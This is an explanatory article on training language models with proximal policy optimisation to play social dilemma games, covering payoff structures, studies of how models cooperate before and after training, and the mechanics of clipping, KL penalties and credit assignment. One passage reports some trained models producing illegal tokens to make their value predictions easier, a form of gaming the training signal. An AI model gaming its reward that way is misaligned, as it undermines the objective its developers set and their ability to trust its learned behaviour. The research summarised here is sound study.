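# Training language models with proximal policy optimisation to play social dilemma games

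## What is a social dilemma game, and how do language models play one untrained?

In a social dilemma game, each player earns more by acting selfishly than by helping the others, but everyone earns less if all act selfishly than if all help. Economists and biologists have long used such games to study how people come to cooperate. AI researchers now also use them to train large language models, the text-predicting programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. In this training, called reinforcement learning, researchers have a model play a game many times, score its moves, and adjust its weights to make high-scoring moves more likely. A common algorithm for this is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much the model can change in a single update.

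Researchers vary the scoring rule, or reward. It may give the model its own points in the game, penalise it for betraying a player who has just cooperated, or give it the sum of both players' points. They hope to produce a disposition, meaning a stable tendency to act in a certain way across situations. Interest in the method has grown because companies deploy language models as agents that act for one user and deal with agents acting for another. A game is simple enough that researchers can work out on paper what behaviour a reward should produce, then check whether the model learned it.

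Before its first game, the model has already been trained on a great deal of text, some of it about these games, and its developer has usually also trained it to follow instructions and give answers that people like. Game training therefore starts from habits the model already has.

### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known social dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect, without talking. *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024), the main example of this kind of training, used the payoffs below. The model's points come first in each cell.

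| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Model cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Model defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, the model gets 3 points for cooperating and 4 for defecting. If the other player defects, the model gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Defecting earns 1 extra point in either case, so a player who cares only about its own score in a single round does better by defecting, whatever the other player does. Game theorists call such a move dominant. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, an outcome that neither player can improve for itself by changing its move alone. But each player gets only 1 point from mutual defection, compared with 3 from mutual cooperation.

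The payoffs in the table are equivalent to each player starting the round with 1 point and cooperating by giving up that point so that the other player receives 3. Each player who cooperates therefore adds 2 points to the joint total, which is 2 when both defect, 4 when one defects and 6 when both cooperate.

In some prisoner's dilemmas, the gain from defecting depends on what the other player does. In a popular version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting therefore gains 2 points against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. Such differences between games matter when comparing studies, because a model that defects more in one experiment may simply face a bigger temptation or risk there.

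### What repetition changes

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players play repeated rounds and can react to earlier ones. A player who defects still gains a point in that round but can lose points later if the other player retaliates.

The simplest way to respond to another player's moves is tit for tat: cooperate in the first round, then copy the other player's last move. The strategy proved particularly effective in the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournament (*CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Tit for tat never defects first, punishes a defection in the next round, and goes back to cooperating once the other player does. But if one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, they take turns defecting until another mistake breaks the cycle. Tennant and colleagues used tit for tat as a training opponent.

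How much retaliation matters depends on the probability δ of another round. A player who always cooperates with tit for tat earns 3 points a round. Defecting once and then returning to cooperation earns 1 extra point immediately, but in the next round the player cooperates while tit for tat defects, and gets 0 instead of 3. Cooperation is therefore better when δ is above one third, because the expected loss of 3δ is then greater than the gain of 1. The same threshold applies to permanent defection, which earns 4 points in the first round and 1 in every later round.

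This depends on the players not knowing which round is the last. If they know, defection is dominant again in that round, because it can't affect any later round. Players who foresee this have no future cooperation to protect in the second-to-last round, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Game theorists call this backward induction.

Three other games appear often in this research. In the stag hunt, mutual cooperation is the best result for each player, so a player who trusts the other to cooperate wants to cooperate too. But a lone cooperator gets the lowest payoff, so two players who distrust each other can get stuck defecting.

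In chicken, mutual defection is the worst result for both players. Each does best by defecting while the other cooperates, so a player's best move is the opposite of the other's.

In a public goods game, each player decides how much of their money to put into a shared pool, which is then multiplied by a fixed factor and split equally among all players. The factor is greater than one but smaller than the number of players, so a contribution makes the group richer overall, but the contributor gets back only part of it.

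### How a language model makes a move, and what counts as feedback

A language model receives a text, the prompt, and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To have it play a game, researchers write the payoffs and the last moves into the prompt and ask for a choice. A program reads the tokens the model generates as its move, looks up the payoff, writes the result into the next prompt and asks again.

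In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) labelled the two options with neutral letters such as F and J, so that the word "cooperate" would not bias the model's choice. They took whichever letter the model gave the higher probability after the prompt as its choice. The model's weights did not change between rounds, so its only information about its opponent came from the prompt.

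Akata and colleagues also tried several smaller open models, with 7 to 40 billion parameters, but left them out of the main experiments because they picked whichever option came first more than 95 per cent of the time. A model like that will look like a consistent cooperator or a consistent defector depending on which option the prompt lists first.

Training also needs feedback on the moves. In work on social dilemmas, this is usually a score that a program computes from the game, such as the model's own points. Sometimes a second language model grades the answer, which is useful when the answer is free text that no payoff table covers. Human ratings are rare here, although they are central to training chat assistants, where people compare answers and a reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer. Tennant and colleagues contrast this practice with their computed rewards, which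 define the value to be taught explicitly, whereas a preference model leaves it implicit in thousands of individual judgements. However, a formula covers only the model's moves in the game.

### How models play before any game training

"Untrained" in what follows means without training on the games. Most of the models had already been through their developers' full training.

Akata and colleagues had five models, including OpenAI's GPT-4, play ten-round games with each other and with simple scripted opponents. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player got 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 10 and the other got 0. When one scripted opponent defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine, GPT-4 never cooperated with it again after the first round.

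The researchers tested whether the wording was responsible by changing the order and names of the options, replacing points with dollars or coins, and adding cover stories. Against the same opponent, joint cooperation stayed at or below 10 per cent in all but two variants. When they told GPT-4 in advance that the opponent would defect once and then cooperate, it defected in every round. When they told it instead that other players sometimes make mistakes, it began to cooperate again.

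Akata and colleagues describe GPT-4 as selfish and unforgiving. Constant defection is partly defensible in this game, because the number of rounds was known and backward induction therefore recommends it. A lone cooperator also forgoes 5 points in this payoff table, compared with 1 in the table of Tennant and colleagues. But GPT-4's defection seems more like a habit of never forgiving than a calculation, since its play did not change in the last round or with the stated chance of another round.

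Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, measured the models' habits more directly. Instead of playing out games and recording the scores, they asked each model for its move in the first round and in a round following each of the four possible outcomes of the previous one. They put each question to each model 50 times, with payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0, options named L and R, and no mention of cooperation. The answers amount to a model's policy, which is its probability of each move in each situation, at least for a player that remembers only one round.

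Four of the five models cooperated in all 50 first rounds, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 41. All of them cooperated after mutual cooperation. They differed in what they did once something had gone wrong:

- Claude Sonnet 4 defected only after the other player had exploited it, and cooperated in every other situation.
- GPT-4o cooperated after mutual cooperation and never otherwise. Game theorists call this strategy Grim, because a single defection ends cooperation for good.
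- GPT-5 cooperated 27 times out of 50 after it had itself exploited the other player. Gemini did so once.
- Llama 3.3 70B was the only one that sometimes forgave being exploited, in 13 cases out of 50. It cooperated 28 times after mutual defection, and Gemini 21 times.

GPT-4o follows the same policy that Akata and colleagues saw in its predecessor, GPT-4, in a different game with a different prompt. This makes it less likely that the policy is a quirk of the prompt's wording.

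In other respects, the policies were easy to change by adding a single sentence to the prompt, as Pal and colleagues did. "Exploit the other agent as much as possible" made all five models defect constantly, though GPT-5 and Llama were less consistent in the opening move. "Be a saint" made four of them cooperate unconditionally. Even the milder "Maximize your own number of points" made Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini defect almost always. This makes it harder to show that training has instilled a selfish or generous disposition, because a single sentence can produce the same moves without training.

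Most of the models also failed to adjust to the end of a game. When they played each other for exactly ten rounds and knew it, all except GPT-5 kept cooperating through the last round, where defecting would have gained points at no risk. GPT-5 defected only in the last round. So most of these models did not cooperate because of a calculation about future rounds, and GPT-4 had not defected because of one either.

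### Does reasoning make models more selfish?

Some newer models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a public goods game to test whether these models cooperate less. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every copy received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute to a pool, which grew by a factor of 1.6 before the players shared it. The copies could also join a group whose members could spend tokens to reward or punish each other. Each token spent either added 1 token to another member's total or removed 3. The prompt gave the rules and the history of play but no goal.

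None of the four conventional models free-rode, which the researchers defined as contributing 5 tokens or fewer. Llama 3.3 70B gave 18.7 tokens on average, close to the 18.3 that people gave in the experiment on which the researchers modelled the game. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini gave an average of 5.4 tokens and free-rode in 69 per cent of cases, while o1-preview gave 9.2 and free-rode in 51 per cent.

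The paper's title overstates its results. OpenAI's o3-mini, which lets the user set how much it reasons, contributed 9.3 tokens at the low setting, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. Free-riding went from 7 per cent at low to none at medium and 30 per cent at high. If reasoning itself made models selfish, contributions should have fallen. The comparison between the two groups also cannot separate the effect of reasoning from that of every other difference in how the companies built and trained the models.

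Newer evidence has blurred the contrast. Tewolde and colleagues tested six more recent models in four dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. In the single-round versions, all six always defected, whether or not they were reasoning models. In most of their written justifications, the models cited their own payoff as at least part of the reason. The same models cooperated more when the researchers let them play repeatedly, sign contracts that attach payments to moves, or hand the decision to a trusted mediator, although repetition had a much smaller effect when opponents varied. A competent selfish player would behave in roughly this way. Selfish play would also explain why Pal and colleagues found so much cooperation, since their prompt described a game of several rounds.

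Adding a moral context to a game does not reliably change how language models play it. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) placed models in repeated prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games with an explicit moral context, so that the profitable move was also the unethical one. The models often failed to act on that context, particularly when doing so lowered their payoff.

### What post-training does to cooperation

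These studies examine finished models, and cannot show at which point in training the habits arose. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *COOPSHIFT*, compared successive saved versions, or checkpoints, of the same models. They took seven families of open models with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, and three checkpoints from each:

- Base, after pretraining on large amounts of text.
- SFT, after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers.
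- Aligned, after a further stage that optimises preferences or rewards.

The label "Aligned" covers three training methods. Four of the seven model families used direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Two used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), with a reward learned from human preferences. The seventh, a mathematics model, used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a relative of PPO that compares each answer with a group of others.

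Copies of each checkpoint played one another for 200 rounds in seven games, including a public goods game and a three-player prisoner's dilemma based on gifts, like the one in the table above. The games had 84 payoff settings in total. The prompt included a 99 per cent chance of another round and an instruction to maximise long-run points. Players could see either the last two rounds or the last forty, depending on the condition.

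A longer memory lowered cooperation, although the extra evidence it gives each player about its partners ought to help, if anything. Liu and colleagues call this effect the memory curse. When the number of visible rounds rose from two to forty, cooperation averaged over the six games with two options fell by 1.2 percentage points in the Base models, 8.1 in the SFT models and 10.9 in the Aligned models. It fell in all seven families at both later stages, and in six of them it fell more than at Base. The exception was InternLM2, whose Base model lost 7.6 points and whose later checkpoints lost less than 3. Most of the difference between the Base and Aligned models was already present after supervised fine-tuning. From SFT to Aligned, the decline grew by an average of only 2.8 points, with an interval that includes zero, so it would be wrong to attribute the curse mainly to preference training.

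Cooperation levels differed even more than the declines. In the gift-giving prisoner's dilemma with forty visible rounds, Base models cooperated about 54 per cent of the time, SFT models 13 to 16 per cent and Aligned models 9 to 12 per cent, depending on the payoffs.

The figures for individual model families cast doubt on the idea that pretraining produces cooperators and later training spoils them. The Base average of 54 per cent combines SmolLM2, which cooperated almost every time, with OLMo and the Qwen3 model behind Nemotron, which almost never did. SmolLM2's Base model chose the cooperative option at least 99 per cent of the time in all five symmetric two-option games, whatever the payoffs. But in the traveller's dilemma, where two players each name a sum and do best together by naming high ones, it named sums close to the lowest allowed, which a truly cooperative player would not do.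 A fixed preference for one answer, such as the first on the list, could produce both results, much as in the small models that Akata and colleagues set aside. After post-training, models reduced their cooperation more steeply when cooperating lost them more or earned them less. Some of the cooperation that disappeared may therefore never have been a response to the game.

Liu and colleagues suggest that a feedback loop explains why more history hurts cooperation: a model that stops cooperating after a defection changes what its partner sees next, the partner stops too, and neither readily resumes. The unforgiving policies of GPT-4 and GPT-4o would have this effect. An old defection soon drops out of a prompt that shows only two rounds, but a forty-round history keeps it visible as a reason to retaliate. This is still a conjecture, and self-play is a crude test of it because changing the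 checkpoint changes the player and its partners at the same time.

A separate test avoids that problem by giving different checkpoints the same records of past public goods games and asking for one decision. Showing them the records lowered average contributions by 16 percentage points at the SFT stage and 22 at the Aligned stage when the prompt said another round was likely, and by 16 and 12 points when it said the round was the last. The effect varied widely between model families, especially in the last-round condition. But past behaviour cannot change what a contribution earns in a final round, so the average drop there looks more like a habit of reciprocating than strategy.

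Single questions can also be misleading about a model. When asked for one decision in the public goods game, Aligned checkpoints contributed 8.6 percentage points more than SFT checkpoints. Over 200 rounds with a long history, that advantage disappeared, and they contributed 0.8 points less. In the volunteer's dilemma, where one player must bear a cost for everybody to benefit, an advantage of 2.7 points became a deficit of 7.3, and all seven families shifted in the same direction.

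Liu and colleagues followed one model family, Nemotron-Cascade, through seven training checkpoints. The figures below are average cooperation rates, in per cent, across the six two-option games. The last column is the change in percentage points when the number of visible rounds rises from two to forty.

| Checkpoint, in order of training | One isolated decision | Two rounds visible | Forty rounds visible | Change |
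|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 57.8 | 60.9 | 54.5 | −6.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.0 | 56.4 | 45.8 | −10.6 |
| RLHF | 50.6 | 58.6 | 38.7 | −19.9 |
| Instruction-following RL | 66.1 | 67.6 | 55.9 | −11.7 |
| Mathematics RL | 63.4 | 69.1 | 57.5 | −11.6 |
| Programming RL | 59.9 | 63.1 | 55.5 | −7.5 |
| Software-engineering RL | 60.4 | 64.7 | 54.3 | −10.4 |

Learning from human preferences raised this model's cooperation by nearly 12 points in isolated decisions but lowered it by 7 in long games with a long memory. The next stage rewarded the model for keeping to explicit constraints on its answers, which had nothing to do with games or other players, yet cooperation in the long games rose by 17 points. These results come from a single family of models, and another might respond differently. Still, a rise in cooperation after training on the prisoner's dilemma could likewise come from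 the extra training rather than from the reward for cooperating. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to measure the starting model in the same games with the same prompts, and preferably train a second copy on a reward unrelated to cooperation.

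## How does proximal policy optimisation change a model's moves?

In each training cycle, PPO raises the probability of moves that did better than expected and lowers the probability of the others. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) and tested it on simulated robots and Atari video games.

### One training cycle

Tennant and colleagues ran 1,000 cycles on Gemma2-2b-it, a small, open, instruction-following model from Google. Each prompt showed only the previous round, with "action1" for cooperating and "action2" for defecting. In the first prompt of each cycle, random moves stood in for the previous round. No prompt mentioned the prisoner's dilemma, but each asked which action the model would take to get the highest score, even when the reward was for something else. A reward for cooperating therefore had to counteract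 an instruction much like the one that made three models defect almost always in Pal and colleagues' experiments.

The model then samples a move from its probabilities instead of always taking the most likely one. If defection has a probability of 0.10, the model defects in about one game in ten. Training depends on these occasional defections, because a program can only score moves that the model makes.

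Once the program has looked up the reward, it compares it with a prediction. In TRL, the open-source library that Tennant and colleagues used, the model has an extra output layer called a value head, as Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes. The value head predicts the reward from the same prompt. In a one-round game, the advantage is the reward minus this prediction. Suppose the value head predicts 3.4 points against a player who is about to cooperate. Defecting earns 4 points, an advantage of +0.6, and cooperating earns 3, an advantage of −0.4. Training also adjusts the value head to reduce the squared error of its predictions. If the model comes to defect every time, the prediction rises to 4, the advantage falls to zero and the policy stops changing.

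Tennant and colleagues updated the model after every five moves against tit for tat, or every three against another learning model. They used such small batches partly to fit in the memory of a single graphics processor. A full run against tit for tat used about 5,000 moves.

The update changes only a LoRA adapter. LoRA freezes the large matrices that hold most of a language model's weights and adds to some of them the product of two thin matrices, which training adjusts. The thickness of the thin matrices is called the rank. A 2,000 by 2,000 matrix has 4 million weights, while its adapter has 256,000 at rank 64 and 8,000 at rank 2. Tennant and colleagues used rank 64, which came to about 5 per cent of the model's parameters. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained the same model with rank 2, which was still enough to change its play completely.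 Because the original weights stay intact, switching the adapter off restores the model as it was before training.

### The clipped objective

Playing games takes time, so PPO usually takes several gradient steps on each batch. But a batch is a small sample, and repeated steps on it can push the policy much too far. Schulman and colleagues limit this by maximising the following objective:

L(θ) = E [ min( rₜ(θ) · Aₜ , clip(rₜ(θ), 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aₜ ) ]

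where rₜ(θ) = π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ)

The symbols have these meanings:

- θ stands for the weights that training can change, here mainly those of the adapter.
- E is the average over all moves in the batch, and t numbers the moves.
- sₜ is the situation the model faced, meaning its prompt, and aₜ is the move it made.
- π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the current weights give to that move, and π_old(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability it had when the model played the game.
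- rₜ(θ) is the ratio of the two probabilities. Despite the letter, it is not a reward.
- Aₜ is the estimated advantage of the move.
- ε sets how far the ratio can move before clipping begins. Schulman and colleagues suggest 0.2.
- clip(rₜ(θ), 1 − ε, 1 + ε) is the ratio itself if it lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and otherwise the nearer of these two limits.
- min picks the smaller of the two products.

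Suppose the model defected when its probability of defecting was 0.50. The table shows how the objective for this move changes with that probability, for advantages of +1 and −1.

| New probability of defecting | Ratio | Objective, advantage +1 | Objective, advantage −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.8 |
| 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| 0.60 | 1.2 | 1.2 | −1.2 |
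| 0.65 | 1.3 | 1.2 | −1.3 |

With an advantage of +1, the objective rises with the move's probability until it reaches 0.60. At 0.65 the ratio is 1.3, but the objective uses the clipped value of 1.2 because it is smaller. The gradient is therefore zero above 0.60, and this move no longer pushes the probability up.

With an advantage of −1, the objective improves as defection becomes less likely, but only until its probability falls to 0.40. Below that, the objective stays at −0.8 and the gradient is again zero. Taking the minimum matters when the probability has moved the wrong way. If the probability of defection has risen to 0.65, the objective is −1.3 rather than the clipped −1.2, so the gradient still pushes the probability back down.

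Clipping removes the incentive to push a move's probability past the limit, but it doesn't strictly prevent this. A single large step can overshoot, and training on other moves in the batch can also carry the probability past the limit because all the moves depend on the same weights. The limit also resets with every batch, so four successive batches could raise the probability of defection from 0.50 to 0.60, 0.72, 0.86 and then close to 1.

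Because the limit applies to a ratio, the probability of a rare move can change less in one batch than that of a common move. If defection does better than expected, its probability can rise from 0.10 to only 0.12 before the gradient vanishes. If cooperation does worse than expected in the same batch, its probability can fall from 0.90 to 0.72, which leaves 0.28 for defection. A model that starts out cooperative may therefore learn to defect mainly from rounds in which cooperation did worse than expected.

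Clipping has no effect on the first gradient step after a batch, because the weights haven't changed yet and every ratio is exactly 1. Garcia Segura and colleagues went through each batch of 100 moves once, in ten groups of ten, so clipping could apply from the second group on. For some of their players, they lowered ε from 0.2 to 0.0001 to make training more stable. At that setting, a move that starts with a probability of 0.50 gets no further push upward once its probability reaches 0.50005.

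Schulman and colleagues compared objectives on seven simulated robot tasks, scoring a random policy 0 and the best result 1. Clipping with ε at 0.2 scored 0.82 on average. Without any limit, the average was −0.39, worse than random, because training failed badly on one of the tasks. This is evidence that a limit is useful, but the robots learned from scratch with small networks, so the same ε may not suit a language model choosing between two words.

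### The KL penalty and where it leads

Clipping compares the policy with the one that played the latest batch. It slows training down, but it does not keep the model near its starting point. For that, researchers use a KL penalty, which compares the policy with the reference model, the frozen copy from before training. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, subtracted the penalty from the reward of each answer:

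R(a) − β · log( p(a) / p_ref(a) )

R(a) is the original reward for answer a, p(a) is its current probability, p_ref(a) is its probability in the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the probability of defection has risen from 0.10 to 0.80 and β is 0.2, each defection loses 0.42 points. The probability of cooperation has then fallen from 0.90 to 0.20, and each cooperation gains 0.30 points. The average deduction is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

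Ziegler and colleagues wanted the penalty to keep the text varied and coherent, and to stop the model from writing text so unusual that their learned reward model would score it incorrectly. The last purpose doesn't apply in a matrix game, because the payoff table gives the correct reward however the model plays. Tennant and colleagues use the penalty to keep the model from losing other abilities, such as producing coherent language.

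The penalty also makes it possible to calculate where training should end. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one move to another cannot bring any gain. The reward minus the penalty must therefore be the same for every move, and solving for p(a) gives

p(a) = p_ref(a) · exp( R(a) / β ) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read this as a case of updating a belief: the reference model supplies the prior probabilities, and the reward acts as evidence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives the same formula and notes that it holds whether the reward comes from human preferences or from an automatic check. It therefore covers points from a payoff table as well.

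If a reference model cooperates with probability 0.90, defecting gains 1 point, and β is 0.2, the factor for defection is exp(1/0.2) = exp(5), or about 148. Multiplying this by the starting probability of 0.10 gives 14.8, compared with 0.90 for cooperation. The probability of defection therefore ends at 14.8 / (14.8 + 0.9), or about 0.94. As a check, both moves are then worth 0.55 points, because defection earns 1 point minus a penalty of 0.45 and cooperation earns 0 points plus a bonus of 0.55.

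The result depends heavily on β. With the same model and the same gain, the probability of defection would end at 0.23 if β were 1, and above 0.999 if it were 0.1. The result also depends on the reference model. If that model cooperated with a probability of 0.999 instead of 0.90, the same reward and the same β of 0.2 would raise the probability of defection to only 0.13. Two models can therefore learn equally well from the same selfish reward and still differ in whether they mostly defect or mostly cooperate. If two moves earn the same reward, the exponential factors cancel and the odds between those moves stay as they were in the reference model.

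Without the KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer. Korbak and colleagues regard this collapse as a basic flaw of reward maximisation for text, where variety is valuable. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, it only means that the model always defects. It does more damage in games that call for unpredictability, such as matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Garcia Segura and colleagues found that, with their usual settings, players in this game settled on fixed moves despite a KL penalty. The researchers had to lower the learning rate and the weight of the value error before the players mixed their moves as theory predicts.

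### Reward scaling and adaptive control

The formula depends only on the ratio of reward to β, so multiplying every payoff by 25 has the same effect on the optimum as dividing β by 25. Tennant and colleagues tried payoffs from 0 to 4 and from 0 to 100. Increasing payoffs this much could turn a weak reward into an overwhelming one.

Reward scaling prevents this by dividing the rewards by a measure of their spread, so their units no longer matter. Normalisation also subtracts the average, which leaves the optimum unchanged because it shifts the rewards for all moves equally. But if a paper scales its rewards, its β cannot be combined with the raw points in its payoff table. If the spread is 2 points, a gain of 1 point counts as half a point, and the probability of defection in the example above ends near 0.58 instead of 0.94. A few large penalties in the data increase the spread, which further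 shrinks the scaled difference between cooperating and defecting.

Adaptive KL control changes β during training. Ziegler and colleagues introduced it because runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference model, which made them hard to compare. Their rule sets a target KL divergence and computes the relative error, (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2. It then multiplies β by 1 plus a tenth of that error. Each update therefore raises β by up to 2 per cent when the KL divergence is above the target and lowers it by up to 2 per cent when it is below.

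Both Tennant and colleagues and Garcia Segura and colleagues used adaptive control. The second group started with a β of 0.2 and kept the library's default target divergence of 6, which is high for a game with one-word moves. A model that goes from defecting with a probability of 0.10 to defecting every time has a divergence of only log(10), or 2.3. If the program measures the divergence for each move separately, such a model never reaches the target, so β would keep falling and the pull towards the reference model would weaken throughout training, however selfish the play became.

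In verl, another training library, the KL penalty in the reward is off by default, and its default coefficient is 0.001, according to the library's documentation, *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)*. With that coefficient, a gain of 1 point would outweigh almost any starting habit. Two studies that both report using PPO may therefore penalise departures from the reference model very differently. Also, 5,000 moves may not be enough to reach the optimum, so the formula is a better guide to the direction of training than to its exact result.

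### What happens when the output is not a move

A language model can answer with any token in its vocabulary, but only a couple are legal moves. Tennant and colleagues gave a reward of −6 for anything else. The illegal output did not enter the opponent's record of the game, but the model still learned from it. Garcia Segura and colleagues set the penalty one point below the lowest payoff in each game, which made it −1 in the prisoner's dilemma. If one player produced an illegal output, the researchers discarded that round for the other player.

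The penalty for an illegal move has to be larger than the penalty for the worst legal move. Tennant and colleagues' deontological reward gives −3 for defecting against a player who has just cooperated. If an illegal move received −1, a model inclined to defect could score higher by writing nonsense than by defecting. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* recommends a similar fixed deduction in ordinary text generation for answers that lack an end marker.

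Software could avoid the problem by blocking every illegal token. Tennant and colleagues decided against this because restricting the output might hide undesirable behaviour, which matters most where safety is at stake. Suppose a model puts 98 per cent of its probability on refusals and other text, 1.5 per cent on cooperating and 0.5 per cent on defecting. With the other text blocked, it would appear to cooperate 75 per cent of the time, although without blocking it would make a legal move only 2 per cent of the time. Garcia Segura and colleagues add that blocking tokens can change the model's scores for them in unexpected ways, and that resampling until a legal token appears takes longer.

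If its output is left unrestricted, a model may never learn to play. In about one in six of Tennant and colleagues' early runs, the model never produced a legal token, and they left these runs out of their results. They also tried many pairs of labels, including A and B, 0 and 1, and random strings, and chose "action1" and "action2" because these gave the most stable training. The published runs therefore show the effect of PPO when training works, but can't be used to estimate how often it works.

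A penalty teaches little if every output is illegal. All of them receive the same −6, and nothing in the reward indicates which tokens would be legal. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, measured how much the starting probability matters by rewarding models only for producing one particular film quotation:

- Qwen2-7B produced it 3.5 per cent of the time before training and 99.9 per cent afterwards.
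- Qwen3-1.7B began at 0.5 per cent and reached only 10 per cent.
- Qwen3-8B, the largest of the three, never produced it in 10,000 attempts before training, and never learned to.

When Clay and colleagues gave partial credit for text that resembled the quotation, Qwen3-1.7B reached nearly 50 per cent. A model can therefore sometimes learn a response that it is unlikely to produce at the start, but if the reward treats all failures alike, the model must first succeed by chance.

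The same applies to legal moves. If defection has a probability of 0.01, about one in twenty batches of five moves will contain a defection, so a run of 1,000 batches should contain enough defections to learn from. At 0.0001, the whole run of 5,000 moves would probably contain one defection or none. A model could then remain cooperative under a selfish reward because it hardly ever tried defecting.

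### Which rounds count towards a move

Whether a model can learn from retaliation in a repeated game depends on how the program assigns credit.

According to Garcia Segura and colleagues, TRL's default PPO handles only contextual bandits, which are problems where each answer is a complete episode with an immediate reward. Tennant and colleagues used TRL and report no change to this part of it, so the advantage of a move in their experiment presumably reflects only one round. Retaliation by the other player changes the next prompt but does not lower the score of the defection that provoked it.

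Garcia Segura and colleagues wrote their own version of PPO, which adds up rewards over a game of 20 rounds. Over two rounds against tit for tat, defecting and then cooperating earns 4 and 0 points, while cooperating twice earns 3 and 3. If each round is its own episode, the first defection scores 4 points, compared with 3 for cooperating, and becomes more likely. It becomes less likely if the program sums the two rounds, because it then scores 4 compared with 6. Tit for tat's retaliation can therefore affect how the model learns from the defection that caused it only if later rewards count towards earlier moves.

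For games of several rounds, Schulman and colleagues compute the advantage from a series of prediction errors:

Aₜ = dₜ + (γλ) · dₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² · dₜ₊₂ + …

where dₜ = Rₜ + γ · V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Rₜ is the reward in round t, and V(sₜ) is the value head's prediction of all the reward still to come. The discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards. Each error dₜ measures how much better or worse things look after the round than before it, and λ determines how much later errors count towards an earlier move. Garcia Segura and colleagues used a γ of 1 and a λ of 0.95, so an error ten rounds later counts for 60 per cent of its full weight. In a one-round episode there is no next situation, so the formula reduces to the reward minus the prediction.

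Long games make it much harder for the value head to predict the remaining reward. In their main experiment, Garcia Segura and colleagues trained one player to influence how the other learned, and summed its rewards over five games in a row, or 100 rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, the remaining total can be anything from 0 to 400 points before the first round, but at most 4 before the last. The value head started with random weights, and its errors outweighed the policy part of the objective by orders of magnitude. Since the value head and the policy share an adapter, correcting the predictions also disrupted the play.

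Some models even learned to produce illegal tokens because this made the value head's predictions easier, since a player that always answers illegally receives the same penalty every round. The way the program estimates advantages can thus lead a model to behaviour that the game reward discourages. Garcia Segura and colleagues solved the problem by reducing the weight of the value error, to 0.001 in most experiments, compared with 0.2 for ordinary players.

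### GRPO: comparing plays with one another

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does not use a value head. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* credits the method to *DeepSeekMath*, a paper on mathematical reasoning by Shao, Wang and colleagues. The model answers the same prompt several times, and the advantage of each answer is its reward minus the group's average. Suppose the model gives four answers to a cooperating opponent, and two defections earn 4 points each while two cooperations earn 3 each. The average is 3.5, so each defection has an advantage of +0.5 and each cooperation −0.5. If all four answers are the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

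The original version of GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In this example, that makes the advantages +1 and −1 whether defecting gains 1 point or 25. Otherwise GRPO works much like PPO, with the same clipped ratio and usually a KL penalty.

Repeated games make the group comparison difficult. By the tenth round, each game has its own history, so hardly any two prompts are alike. A program could sample several continuations from every prompt in every game, but the number of plays would soon become unmanageable. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, compare complete games instead. They play K games from the same random seed, so that chance events such as the value of the goods are the same in all of them. For game k and round t, the advantage is

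Aₜ(k) = Gₜ(k) − average of Gₜ over the other K − 1 games

where Gₜ is the sum of the player's rewards from round t to the end, with later rewards discounted. The same seed matters because luck can be much larger than the effect of a move. In one of their games, Trust-and-Split, a private rock-paper-scissors hand determines whether a player values each coin at 1 or 10. The players exchange messages and then each proposes how many coins to take. If the program compared games with different hands, a player would get credit for having drawn a good one.

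Piche and colleagues tested the baseline by removing it from their full method, which also includes Advantage Alignment, a technique for training cooperators that resist exploitation. In Trust-and-Split, the average reward per round fell from 41.3 to 27.0, and learning stalled near the starting model. In a simpler game of dividing items without messages, the reward fell only from 111.4 to 108.3, well within the variation between runs. Removing the baseline made no difference in the prisoner's dilemma, because the game has no chance events and the baseline is the average of the whole batch either way.

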